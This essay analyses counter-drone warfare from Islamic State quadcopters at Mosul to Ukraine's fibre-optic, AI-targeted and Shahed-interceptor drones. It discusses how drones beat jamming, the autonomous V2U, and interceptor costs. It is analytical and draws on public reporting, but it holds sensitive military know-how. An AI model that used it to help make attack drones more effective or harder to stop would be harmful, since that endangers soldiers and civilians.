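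*The Drone Wars*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the two aircraft as remotely piloted, so this was probably an early case of drones stopping a drone. The magazine's earlier article *Air Force Looks to Counter Drone Threat* calls them only "intelligence, surveillance, and reconnaissance assets", a term that also covers aircraft with crews. The Air Force never disclosed the technique. Defense Systems' *Air Force counters ISIS explosive-laden drone attacks* (2016) suggests jamming of the control signal, but only in describing how such operations usually work. Its summary credits the aircraft with stopping two drones, while its text and all the other accounts give one.

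According to *Air Force Zaps ISIS Drone with Electronic Weapon* (2016), a report on Military.com, James said that the Air Force went after this drone because it had killed four people. Other reports of her speech treat the deaths as a separate incident, which makes more sense because the drone of 2 October had already blown up. The figure of four seems to combine the two people that drone killed with the two it wounded.

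The episode showed that aircraft built for other work could stop a quadcopter. James drew the same lesson, saying that the answer might be existing equipment packaged differently rather than a new weapon. But this was a slow way to defend Mosul. The aircraft needed somebody else to find the target, and a quadcopter can direct a lot of mortar fire in 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 30 drones arriving one after another would have occupied the same two aircraft for seven and a half hours.

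### Attacking the people and workshops behind the drones

After the booby-trapped drone killed the Kurdish fighters, the Air Force gave the 15th Intelligence Squadron the job of working out what to attack. Bultman (2016), in *Adversaries’ ever-changing tactics require quick responses*, reports that other analysts expected this to take 11 or 12 weeks. The squadron produced a targeting study of more than 57 pages in nearly 90 percent less time.

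Major General Jay Silveria, deputy commander of US air forces in the region, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2017 that he would rather a drone "not show up". He argued that a quadcopter belongs to a larger weapons system with leaders, storage sites, pilots who have to train and a chain of suppliers, and that the coalition should go after all of it.

In the summer of 2017 American aircraft destroyed several drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders who reportedly obtained, armed or distributed the drones. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, reported in *Strikes Kill ISIS Drone Experts* (2017) that airstrikes in eastern Syria between 12 and 14 September killed three more drone specialists and destroyed a research workshop.

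By late September, US-backed fighters in Iraq and Syria had reported only seven drones that month (Hennigan, 2017, *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead*, Los Angeles Times). American officials attributed the fall to the airstrikes. The airstrikes were part of the cause, but the group had also lost Mosul in July and was losing Raqqa, its Syrian capital. Rassler considers the group's control of cities and factories critical to building its drone fleet, so the drone programme would have shrunk with its territory even without a special campaign against it. Jamming probably explains less of the fall, because it protected only the places that had a jammer.

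If AI agents flew the drones, Silveria's list would have no pilots to kill or pilot schools to bomb. An attacker could copy the software to a new drone in minutes, but would still need to obtain the aircraft, batteries and explosives.

### What captured drones revealed

Jamming often left a drone in good enough condition to examine, which was an advantage over explosives. Chovil says only that captured drones taught the coalition about the group's tactics. Investigators outside the military have said more about what they learned.

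Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, used serial numbers to track nine of the group's drones back to their original purchase. Seven came from sellers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. Somebody bought one through an Indian website in August 2016 and activated it that November, apparently in the United Kingdom, though the buyer may have disguised the location. Investigators found it soon afterwards in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar.

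Court cases exposed a second network, which two Bangladeshi brothers ran through companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. Its suppliers did not overlap with the sellers of the nine drones, so Islamic State either had several independent channels or changed sellers over time. Damien Spleeters, who led the tracing work in Iraq and Syria, warned that without action on supply, governments would be stuck in a "continuous cycle" of bombing each new invention and its operators.

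Papers from Mosul include a four-page drone mission form with checklists for before and after the flight and boxes to tick for the type of mission, one of them marked "bombing". Fighters filled in these forms during 2015, at least a year before the bombing campaign intensified.

Collecting this evidence was dangerous because a drone that had landed could still explode, as the deaths of 2 October 2016 had shown.

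### Flying without the pilot's signal

The weakness of control-link jamming was public knowledge before the fighting reached west Mosul. In late 2016, an article in The Cipher Brief warned that a drone following pre-set waypoints, or map points, flies on without its pilot. The article also described a drawback of jamming satellite navigation instead. The drone may circle until the signal returns or the battery runs out, so the defender has to keep jamming, which becomes harder with several drones in the air. The DroneDefender's second function could block the satellite signal, which stopped a drone from following waypoints but also from flying home.

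Waypoint flight would have been of limited use to the Islamic State in Mosul. A drone on a fixed route can photograph a street or bomb a known position, but it cannot follow a column that turns a corner. Its pilot also cannot use pictures that arrive after landing to guide a car bomb. Rassler wrote in July 2018 that nobody had yet demonstrated a case of the group using pre-programmed drones.

An airbase, on the other hand, doesn't move. On the night of 5 January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked Russian bases in western Syria, ten at the Khmeimim airbase and three at the naval facility in Tartus. The Jamestown Foundation reported that they came from up to 100 km away, far beyond the few kilometres over which the Mosul pilots controlled their quadcopters. The Russian defence ministry presented maps of pre-set routes that it said it had downloaded from captured drones. It reported no damage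 or casualties, and said that anti-aircraft systems shot down seven of the drones and electronic warfare units stopped the other six.

Those six need explaining if the drones had no pilots. RFE/RL's *Russia Says 13 Drones Used In Attack On Its Air Base* (2018) reports the ministry's claim that its forces overpowered some drones' radio signals and took control of them, but a drone on a pre-set route has no pilot's signal to overpower. The ministry also said that the attack was guided by satellite navigation, so Russian units most likely jammed or spoofed the satellite signals. If so, flying by waypoints protected the drones from jamming of a pilot's signal but not from interference with their navigation.

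The ministry may also have embellished its story. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar*, an analysis by an American research group that investigates disinformation, found no concrete evidence for several of the ministry's claims, including the suggestion that the attackers must have had help from a technologically advanced country. The drones' parts were on sale online. The ministry had also largely described an attack on Khmeimim on 31 December as mortar fire, though The Wall Street Journal reported that militants had used drones then too. The January attack is good evidence that jamming control links is not enough to protect a base. It is much weaker evidence of how reliably jamming satellite navigation stops the drones that control-link jamming can't, because the only count comes from the side that wanted to look well defended.

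Rassler had anticipated something like this. In early 2017, while jammers were still arriving in Iraq, Defense One quoted his advice to "game out creative and inexpensive ways to defeat countermeasures" before the jihadists found them. He based this advice on years of jihadist efforts to disrupt American drones.

The Islamic State's experience only partly supported his view. The group reportedly used simple alterations to get round a no-fly zone over Mosul in the drones' software, though Rassler was unsure whether these worked. Its drone bombers did not make the more important change, which was to stop relying on a radio link. Many roadside bombers had done so by switching to wires and pressure plates, but they had several years to adapt. The Islamic State lost Mosul within months of the jamming truck's arrival, and airstrikes were killing the engineers who might have found a solution.

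Someone other than Islamic State probably carried out the attack at Khmeimim. The Moscow Times reported that no group had claimed responsibility and that Russian military sources suspected Ahrar al-Sham, another Islamist group. The attackers used a method published more than a year earlier, with parts they could buy online.

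## Ukraine's front line: jamming, cable-guided drones and on-board targeting

The Islamic State lost Mosul before its drone bombers found a way to fly without a radio link. Russia and Ukraine have been fighting on a far larger scale since February 2022. Both have factories and engineers, and each has had time to answer the other's countermeasures several times. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, reports that small drones now cause about 80 percent of battlefield casualties. The study is based on 38 interviews, many of them with Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers.

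Most of this contest concerns the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small attack quadcopter. Its pilot watches the camera feed through goggles and steers the drone into the target. A basic one costs a few hundred dollars. Ukraine's forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, so even a small change in the share that got through had a large effect.

### Mass jamming, 2022 and 2023

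In the artillery battles of 2022, Russia set up as many as ten electronic-warfare systems along a 20 km stretch of front. The systems disrupted navigation and located Ukrainian transmitters for Russian guns to shell. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, estimated that Russia had about one major system for every 10 km of front and that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month (quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"*). Jamming did not account for all of those losses, because Russian air defences had also improved.

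By one estimate, jamming brought down more than half of all small attack drones, and in many cases the jammer belonged to the drone's own side. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025) found that only 10 to 20 percent of manually piloted drones hit their targets, which is consistent with the estimated share lost to jamming. Jamming a little over half of them would explain most of the misses, and pilot error, faults and gunfire could explain the rest.

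Losses to friendly jamming are harder to measure, because a pilot whose screen goes blank usually can't tell whose jammer did it. These losses happen because a jammer blocks every receiver on its frequency, including those on its own side. American troops in Iraq discovered this when their jammers cut off their own radios. RUSI noted that Russian crews tended not to coordinate their jamming. Soldiers also struggle to tell friendly drones from hostile ones when many units have thousands in the air, so they have good reason to switch on the jammer whenever they hear a motor.

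### New frequencies and better radios, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 most FPV drones used one of two main frequency bands for their control links. Over the next two years, both sides spread out across a much wider range, so jammers had to divide their power among more bands. If a jammer that splits its power equally between two bands has to cover eight, each band gets a quarter of the power it had before. By the free-space formula, this halves the jammer's reach and cuts the area it protects to a quarter, so the defender needs four jammers where one was enough. Molloy found that jamming along the front did not cover all the frequencies in use.

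Drone makers also replaced analogue video with digital. Anyone with a suitable receiver could watch an analogue drone's video and work out where it was heading, which gave soldiers a few moments' warning. Digital links with frequency hopping made this much harder. Some crews also flew a second drone to relay signals to the attack drone. A relay brings the transmitter closer, but the unit needs another aircraft and people to fly it.

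These changes helped only briefly. One Ukrainian interviewee told Molloy that new developments came weekly rather than every few months. This is a soldier's impression, not a measurement, but it is consistent with what Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told the Ukrainian news site Euromaidan Press. He said that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling, and that Brave1 was preparing for a front line where pilots would have no connection to their drones.

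### A cable instead of a radio, from March 2024

On 7 March 2024 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert better known as Flash, reported that Russian FPV drones were being controlled through fibre-optic cables. The cable is about as thin as a human hair and carries commands to the drone and video back, so there is no radio signal to jam and almost nothing for radio detectors to pick up.

The cable has other advantages. Radio-controlled drones lose their signal behind hills and inside buildings, whereas a fibre-optic drone can go down a staircase into a basement where soldiers used to be safe. The picture also stays sharp until impact, so pilots can more easily tell a real vehicle from an inflatable decoy. Some pilots land the drone beside a road, wait for a vehicle, and take off again to hit it. One of Molloy's interviewees described sending a single fibre-optic drone ahead to destroy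 the enemy's jamming station so that cheaper, radio-controlled FPV drones could follow.

Ukrainian engineers copied the Russian drone within a week. Armies had already guided missiles by wire for decades, and one Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022. The company dropped the idea because 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. At that price, 50 km would have cost $100,000.

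Russia's technical lead in fibre-optic drones lasted about a week, but Ukraine could not match its cable supply and factories that quickly. Russian forces were causing serious problems with these drones from the middle of 2024. A year later, the Ukrainian government was still racing to catch up with Russian production, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a report from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the war.

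The advantage over jammers has lasted even longer. More than two and a half years after Beskrestnov's report, neither side has found an electronic way to cut the link. On 19 November 2026 Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, reported that Russia had increased its use of cable-guided Molniyas, fixed-wing attack drones that fly at about 50 metres. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) quotes his warning that they are hard to detect and impossible to jam.

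An AI agent running on a computer at the launch site could fly a fibre-optic drone as a human pilot does, with no radio link to jam. Its operators would still have a simple way to stop the drone independently of the agent. They could cut the cable at the computer, provided the drone was set to land when it lost the connection.

### What the cable costs

In 2025 fibre-optic drones commonly had a range of 10 to 20 km, which rose to 15 to 25 km by January 2026. Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 km, with Russia trying to reach 65 km. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reported in November that 100 km reels were on sale in Russia. A small quadcopter may not be able to lift such a reel and still carry a useful warhead. Fixed-wing drones are more likely to carry the longest cables, since they fly further on the same battery and can lift more.

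A typical FPV quadcopter can lift only about two kilograms, so the more the cable weighs, the less explosive the drone can carry. The spool also makes the drone clumsier and louder. Braszko (2025) adds in *Fiber Optic Drones*, a paper for the U.S. Army's lessons-learned centre, that a long cable pulls on the aircraft like a sail, so pilots need special training.

Accounts differ on how often the cable snags. Braszko writes that it snags surprisingly seldom, even in forests, when the drone flies fast. People who spoke to Molloy described Ukrainian soldiers shooting down Russian drones that had to slow down among the trees in Kursk, the Russian border region that Ukraine invaded in August 2024. Speed may explain the difference. A fast drone leaves its cable behind it, but one that has to search among trees or circle an object is likely to wrap the cable around something, and can also cut it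 with its own propellers.

The cable that guides a drone stays on the ground after the flight. Around Pokrovsk, a town in eastern Ukraine, there was so much of it that it wrapped around the wheels and axles of passing vehicles, and some vehicles got only 100 metres before they stopped.

By mid-2026, the biggest constraint on fibre-optic drones was the price of the cable. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* reported that the price of a 50 km spool had risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV drone could cost as little as $350. If 10 to 20 percent of those radio drones hit, as CSIS estimated, each hit uses up $1,750 to $3,500 worth of drones. At the old spool price, a fibre-optic drone cost roughly $650, so each hit would cost $1,300 even if half the drones missed. At the new price, the drone costs about $2,850,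 so a hit costs about as much as with radio even if the drone never misses.

This comparison overstates the cable's disadvantage a little, because shorter spools cost less and a basic radio-controlled drone can't fly 50 km. Still, the rising price made it harder for Russian units to use fibre-optic drones in large numbers, which no jammer had done. Both sides import most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers.

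The Kyiv Independent considered Ukraine far less dependent on cable than Russia. That may have changed quickly, or may not have been true of every unit. In September 2026, *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that fibre-optic models made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one of Ukraine's forces, but such a large rise despite the high prices suggests that its commanders had little faith in the alternatives.

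### Software that holds a target

The main alternative is on-board targeting, which replaces the link for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot flies the drone by radio until the target appears in the camera picture, and then marks it. The software only has to follow the target the pilot has chosen. It stores what the target looks like, searches each new picture for the closest match, and steers to keep the target in view. If the link fails, the drone continues towards the target without the pilot, even if the target is moving.

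Russia began using such software in the second half of 2023 on the Lancet, a winged attack drone larger than an FPV. That autumn both sides boasted of drones with AI targeting. A few months later Breaking Defense, an American military news site, reported that analysts had concluded neither side's AI targeting worked well enough for war. In a video published in January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War believes Russian developers switched to cable-guided drones partly to avoid waiting for the software to mature.

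By early 2025, the software's makers were reporting much better results. CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and that attackers then needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since an attacker needs about eight drones on average for one hit at a hit rate of 12 percent, and between one and two at 75 percent. But CSIS also says the software makes success "three to four times" more likely, which is true only for a rise from 20 percent to 70 or 80 percent. It also counted a strike as successful if it landed within a reasonable distance of the target, even if it missed a particular point on it.

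A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing such drones for almost two years gave the Institute for the Study of War a less favourable account in May 2025. He called the technology "raw" and said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances, but had trouble following moving targets. He also said the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away. CSIS gives a longer distance, averaging 1 km in combat and reaching up to 2 km in ideal conditions. The figures may refer to different cameras and aircraft, since a cheap FPV camera produces a much poorer picture than the equipment on a larger drone.

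The head of a second Ukrainian company said in 2024 that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line, not next to the targets. On-board targeting helps a drone that loses its link after the pilot has marked a target. A drone that loses its link soon after launch has no marked target for the software to track, and better cameras could not solve that problem.

The equipment adds a few hundred dollars to the price of an FPV drone, which may double it. That is still worth the money if CSIS's hit rate is even roughly right, and the drone keeps its full load of explosives. Training also becomes easier. CSIS reports that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. The more serious drawback is that the drone may hit the wrong object when the pilot can no longer correct the mistake.

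According to CSIS, an enemy can copy a drone's hardware in weeks but has much more trouble copying encrypted software. Software should therefore give its owner a longer lead than cable did, but the lead is probably smaller than this suggests, because developers on both sides build on freely available AI models. A Russian engineer who can't read the program on a captured Ukrainian drone can still start from much the same models as the Ukrainian who wrote it.

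### Choosing a target

Keeping a lock on a target that a person has chosen is much easier than finding one. To choose its own target, a drone has to search an area, recognise military objects among civilian ones, avoid its own side's vehicles, and decide which object to attack. If it chooses badly, it can attack anything within its search area, whereas a drone that loses its lock usually hits something near the intended target.

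In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. The numbers supported this. Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. CSIS had reached a similar view three months earlier and reported that people in the Ukrainian forces still decided whether to attack. More than a dozen specialists interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* agreed that nobody had yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack in one working weapon, though each part was becoming common.

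The Institute's own report described an exception in which Russian drones reportedly picked their targets without an operator's permission. Russia was testing these drones, whose wings were painted in different colours so that they could recognise one another, and was launching 30 to 50 of them a day in groups of two to six.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) has since examined the V2U, which appears to be the same drone. It concluded that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone.

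The missing radio is strong evidence that nobody was steering, but it does not prove by itself that the software was choosing targets, because a drone that flies to a fixed point on the map doesn't need a radio either. CSIS also relies on how the drones behaved, including their apparent choice of targets and their coordination in groups. Together these make a good case that the software was choosing targets, though much of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in showing that Russia uses such weapons.

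The V2U is a real example of the fourth arrangement, with software on board and no link to anyone. It can reportedly also navigate without satellites, by comparing the ground below with stored images. If it mistakes a civilian car for a military one, the people who launched it can't see the mistake or stop it. But its software does a much narrower job than an AI agent would.

Evidence for other claims of autonomy is weaker. The Lancet's makers said their drone had hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, and supporters took this as a sign of advanced AI. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. A Lancet operator described a function that takes over for the final approach, but he switches it on himself after finding the target.

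By mid-2026, Molloy was listing AI-enabled targeting among the combat-proven technologies that Australia should buy immediately. In May, Ukraine's Hornet, a $5,000 drone that can attack partly on its own, was hunting supply vehicles up to 160 km behind the Russian front. The judgement that the revolution had not arrived is therefore out of date for holding a target, at least on fixed-wing drones, but still mostly right for choosing one. The V2U's 30 to 50 launches a day in 2025 were under one percent of the more than 6,000 drones a day that Ukraine alone was using. The National Guard's move to cable is further evidence, because units would hardly buy so much of it if software could reliably do the same job.

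### Finding and hitting drones without a radio

Defenders who had come to rely on radio detectors had to go back to looking and listening for fibre-optic drones. These drones are heavier than radio-controlled ones, so their motors work harder and soldiers can hear them sooner. The cable glints in sunlight, and Braszko cites online reports that it shows up clearly in infrared, though these are weaker evidence than a test. Radar can also detect the drones.

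Hitting a drone is harder than finding it. A soldier told Molloy that it is nearly impossible to hit a small drone with an assault rifle from 300 metres away when it is flying at 60 km/h. At that speed, the drone covers the distance in 18 seconds. Soldiers have therefore been asking for hunting shotguns, which are easier to aim because their pellets spread. But shotguns work only over the last few tens of metres, or two or three seconds of flight. They succeeded in Kursk probably largely because trees had slowed the drones. Both sides also use interceptor drones.

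Braszko advises soldiers to drape nets over the openings of trenches and dugouts, and to dig trenches with overhead cover and no long straight sections for a drone to fly along. Roads need protection too. In July 2025 Ukrainian soldiers told the Institute for the Study of War that Russian drones were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, and that troops were carrying supplies forward on foot. Nets can cover roads, but crews have to keep repairing the holes.

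In *'Smart Barbed Wire'*, Chapple reported on 1 October 2026 that Ukrainian forces had also begun using a fence-like device that snags and cuts the fibre. Drones are more vulnerable to it at longer range, because a drone 20 km from its pilot has 20 km of cable behind it that can be cut. The fence is useless against on-board targeting, and it can't protect a position that the drone reaches before its cable touches the fence.

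Pilots and targeting software both depend on seeing the target. In November 2025 dense fog hid a Russian column advancing on Pokrovsk that drones would normally have destroyed. Camouflage and realistic decoys exploit the same dependence, although developers keep retraining their software to recognise them. An AI agent with a better model would be harder to fool, but it would still need a usable picture.

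### Attacks on the pilots

Because drones are cheap and hard to hit, both armies try to kill the people who fly them. Molloy calls the drone operator "Target #1" in one of his study's headings. Crews place their antennas and ground stations away from themselves, because the enemy can locate the signals and shell the source. A cable removes most of that signal, but when several drones take off from the same place, their cables all lead back to it, and anyone who spots the pattern from above can locate the crew.

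By August 2025, Russian drones were systematically searching for Ukrainian pilots, jammers, radars and command posts, according to RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* describes drone control centres as the main tactical target for Russian forces, whose elite Rubicon drone units can change their methods quickly. Pilots are also hard to replace. Russia reportedly recruited only 16 percent of the students it wanted as drone operators over four months, and standards at Rubicon fell as it expanded.

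AI agents could replace those pilots, but not the rest of the crew. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that a typical FPV team has a pilot, a driver, an antenna technician, an explosives specialist, a commander and guards. Somebody would still have to bring the drones close enough to launch, charge their batteries and arm them, and an enemy could find those people by watching the roads.

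## Interceptor drones against Shahed attack drones

Most FPV drones at the front fly a few tens of kilometres. Russia uses the Shahed against cities further back. It is a one-way attack drone with wings and a propeller, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, puts its warhead at 50 to 100 kilograms. Russia imported the first ones from Iran in 2022 and now builds its own version, the Geran, in Tatarstan. *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (Rushton, 2026) quotes a researcher who says launches rose from about 400 a month in mid-2024 to nearly 7,500 in May 2026.

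Jamming is a weak defence against most Shaheds. Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) reported in March that few Shaheds had a live link to an operator and that the rest flew pre-programmed routes. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, adds that newer models have antennas that resist interference with satellite navigation. The defender therefore has to hit the aircraft itself, as it would with a drone that had an AI model on board and no outside link.

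Ukraine first relied on mobile teams with heavy machine guns and searchlights. In the RUSI commentary *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* (2025), Jack Watling writes that these teams took up about 50,000 people, and that Russia responded by flying Shaheds as high as 13,000 feet, out of the guns' reach. Missiles could reach that height, but Ukraine never had enough of them. In the summer of 2024, Ukrainian crews showed that FPV drones could bring down slow reconnaissance drones, and manufacturers began designing faster ones to catch Shaheds. Ukraine built 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026).

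### From the first sound to the impact

A low-flying Shahed stays beneath the radar horizon of most defence sites, so the first warning often comes from sound. Ukraine has placed cheap microphones densely along the drones' approach routes. The microphones and mobile spotting teams feed a digital map that all air-defence units share. A microphone gives only a rough position, partly because sound takes about nine seconds to travel 3 km, and a drone flying at 180 km/h covers 450 metres in that time.

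Interceptor crews use radar to locate a Shahed precisely. The radars measure height as well as direction and distance, and they can detect a Shahed tens of kilometres away. They also track the interceptor, so the crew can see both aircraft on one screen. Dozens of radars send data to situation centres, where officers decide which crew or weapon should engage each target.

A crew has three or four people: a pilot, a navigator who follows the target on the radar, a technician who prepares the drone, and an engineer who arms it. They take up position near the expected route before the Shaheds cross into Ukraine. A multicopter interceptor can take off within a minute of being placed on its launch pad. A fixed-wing interceptor needs about 15 minutes and a catapult to launch, but it can stay up for more than an hour and land to be used again, so crews mostly use it against reconnaissance drones.

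At first the pilot can't see the target and steers by what the navigator reads off the radar. Suppose the Shahed flies at 180 km/h and the interceptor at 300 km/h. Chasing from behind, the interceptor gains 2 km a minute and closes a 5 km gap in two and a half minutes. Head-on, the same gap closes in under 40 seconds, which leaves the pilot much less time to aim. If the radar position is wrong, the battery may run out before the pilot finds anything. A Ukrainian commander who uses the call sign Phoenix told Air Force Times (2026) that his unit most needed better radar.

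On the final approach, the pilot sees the Shahed through the interceptor's camera, usually a thermal one at night, and either rams it or sets off a charge beside it. Crews aim for the warhead in the nose because a Shahed does far less damage if it explodes in the air than if it falls off course and explodes on the ground.

The best-known interceptors differ mainly in whether a pilot or software steers the final approach. Pilots normally steer Sting by hand. This interceptor from the Ukrainian start-up Wild Hornets costs about $2,300 and reportedly exceeds 300 km/h. According to *Automated shootdown*, P1-Sun, from the Ukrainian company Skyfall, takes off vertically and then tips forward to fly with its bullet-shaped nose first. The same article describes Merops, from a company that Eric Schmidt founded, as semi-autonomous. Octopus, a British-Ukrainian project, steers its own final approach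 using image recognition, much like the on-board targeting of attack drones at the front. Watling writes that this makes a hit significantly more likely, but he gives no hit rate.

All four are meant to destroy the target in the air, and the wreckage falls on whatever is below. The American company Fortem Technologies makes DroneHunter, which carries a small radar and fires nets, for use over people. Scientific American's *Drone-on-Drone Combat in Ukraine Marks a New Era of Aerial Warfare* explains that it tows small drones away and lets larger ones drop under a parachute. The company's chief executive said it had caught more than 5,000 target drones, but those were development flights, not combat. A parachute doesn't disarm a warhead, so a netted Shahed could still explode where it lands.

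### What the Ukrainian figures count

By the end of February 2026, interceptors accounted for about 30 percent of the Russian drones that Ukraine destroyed. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) attributes this figure to Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands the Air Force's unmanned air defences. The figure is a share of the drones destroyed, so it doesn't measure how often interceptors hit their targets. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, credited interceptors with more than 70 percent of the Shaheds downed over Kyiv in February.

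The overall interception rate covers every kind of defence, including missiles, guns and electronic warfare. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV* (Welsch, 2026) puts it at 83 percent for January and 87 percent for February. Russia launched 5,059 long-range drones in February and 658 got through, so Ukraine stopped about 4,400. Thirty percent of that is about 1,320. This fits reasonably well with Syrskyi's statement that interceptors destroyed more than 1,500 drones that month, because his total covers "various types", presumably including reconnaissance drones.

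The defence ministry announced that interceptors had shot down more than 33,000 drones in March, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Receive Twice as Many Interceptor Drones in 2026* (2026). But Russia launched only 6,462 long-range attack drones and decoys that month, as Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026) reports. So more than 26,000 of the drones shot down must have been other types, almost certainly small drones near the front.

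The March count probably also includes more kinds of interceptor. Crews flew about 6,300 interceptor missions in February, and *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports an increase of nearly 55 percent in March. That makes about 9,800 flights, too few to have brought down 33,000 drones. *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) lists October's 43,000 small tactical drones separately from the larger targets.

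Success rates are also uncertain. The National Security and Defense Council claims that more than 60 percent of interceptor missions succeed, and President Zelenskyy has given 68 percent, according to UNITED24 Media. Yet 1,500 kills in 6,300 flights is only 24 percent. The council doesn't define a successful mission and may exclude flights on which the pilot never found a target. Such flights are common. One unit flew the same fixed-wing interceptor 50 times, landing it each time it found nothing.

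Decoys also make the interception rate look higher than it is for armed drones. Decoys are cheap drones, often made of foam and plywood, meant mainly to draw fire. In December 2025, 17 percent of all the drones Russia launched got through. Anokhin calculates that if all of those were armed, 29 percent of the armed drones got through.

Nearly all these numbers come from Ukrainian officials, who want their public and their allies to believe that the defence works. Welsch and Anokhin draw heavily on the same official reports, so they don't independently confirm the numbers. The officials have also published some very poor results, especially for September 2026, which counts in their favour. I would trust the direction of the figures more than their exact size.

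### What it costs to stop one drone

If an interceptor costs $3,000 and each attempt has an independent 60 percent chance of hitting, a crew that keeps trying until it succeeds needs 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, attempts on average. Each kill then costs about $5,000. If the crew instead sends several interceptors at once, the Shahed survives only if they all miss. Two interceptors both miss with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, so the chance of a hit is 84 percent. With three interceptors, it is about 94 percent.

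For 400 Shaheds in one night, the results are:

| Interceptors per Shahed | Chance of a hit | Shaheds that get through | Cost of interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 160 | $1.2 million |
| 2 | 84% | 64 | $2.4 million |
| 3 | 94% | 26 | $3.6 million |

Each additional interceptor per target stops fewer drones than the one before. The third costs another $1.2 million in total and stops 38 more drones, or about $31,000 per additional drone stopped. Crews can use far fewer interceptors if they wait to see whether the first one hits before launching another. Over three rounds, they would launch 400, then 160, then 64 interceptors, for a total of 624 instead of 1,200. This stops the same number of drones, but only if crews have time for all three rounds.

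The weakest part of the example is the assumption that each interceptor hits or misses independently of the others. Wind, fog or a broken radar makes many interceptors miss on the same night. Suppose they hit 70 percent of the time on four nights out of five and 20 percent on the fifth. The average is still 60 percent, but on the fifth night about 205 of the 400 Shaheds get through, even with three interceptors per target.

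On each of the four nights in February when Russia launched around 400 drones, Ukraine intercepted at least 89 percent of them, according to Welsch, so at most about 44 got through on any night. That rate covers all of Ukraine's defences, and many of the drones were decoys, so it doesn't confirm the 60 percent figure for interceptors alone.

Shooting down a Shahed with an interceptor drone costs much less than the Shahed itself. The lowest common estimate for a Shahed is $35,000, which Air Force Times attributes to CSIS. Hanna Hvozdiar, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, puts it at up to $50,000 in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026), and UNITED24 Media says it can exceed $100,000. Even if only 24 percent of interceptor flights succeed and every miss destroys the interceptor, each kill costs about $12,500, roughly a third of the lowest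 estimate for a Shahed.

Estimates for missiles differ far more. Air Force Times puts the cost of a Patriot missile at over $3 million and a NASAMS missile at slightly over $1 million. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* puts a Patriot missile at more than $5 million. Hvozdiar says an air-defence missile costs $20,000 to $30,000.

They are mostly pricing different weapons. Patriot fires several kinds of missile, and Hvozdiar's figure is far too low for any of them. It would fit something like the small guided rockets that Ukrainian F-16s fire at drones. The price of the same missile also varies with the date and size of the order and whether it includes support. The National Security and Defense Council says a kill by an interceptor drone costs over 25 times less than a kill by a Western missile. If the interceptor kill costs $5,000,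 the missile would cost about $125,000, so the council must be averaging several types or estimating very cautiously.

These comparisons leave out the crews and radars, which are scarcer than the drones. In March 2026 the head of a Ukrainian arms-industry association said that factories could make two to three times as many interceptors as the forces needed. A month earlier, Cherevashenko had named staffing as the biggest challenge.

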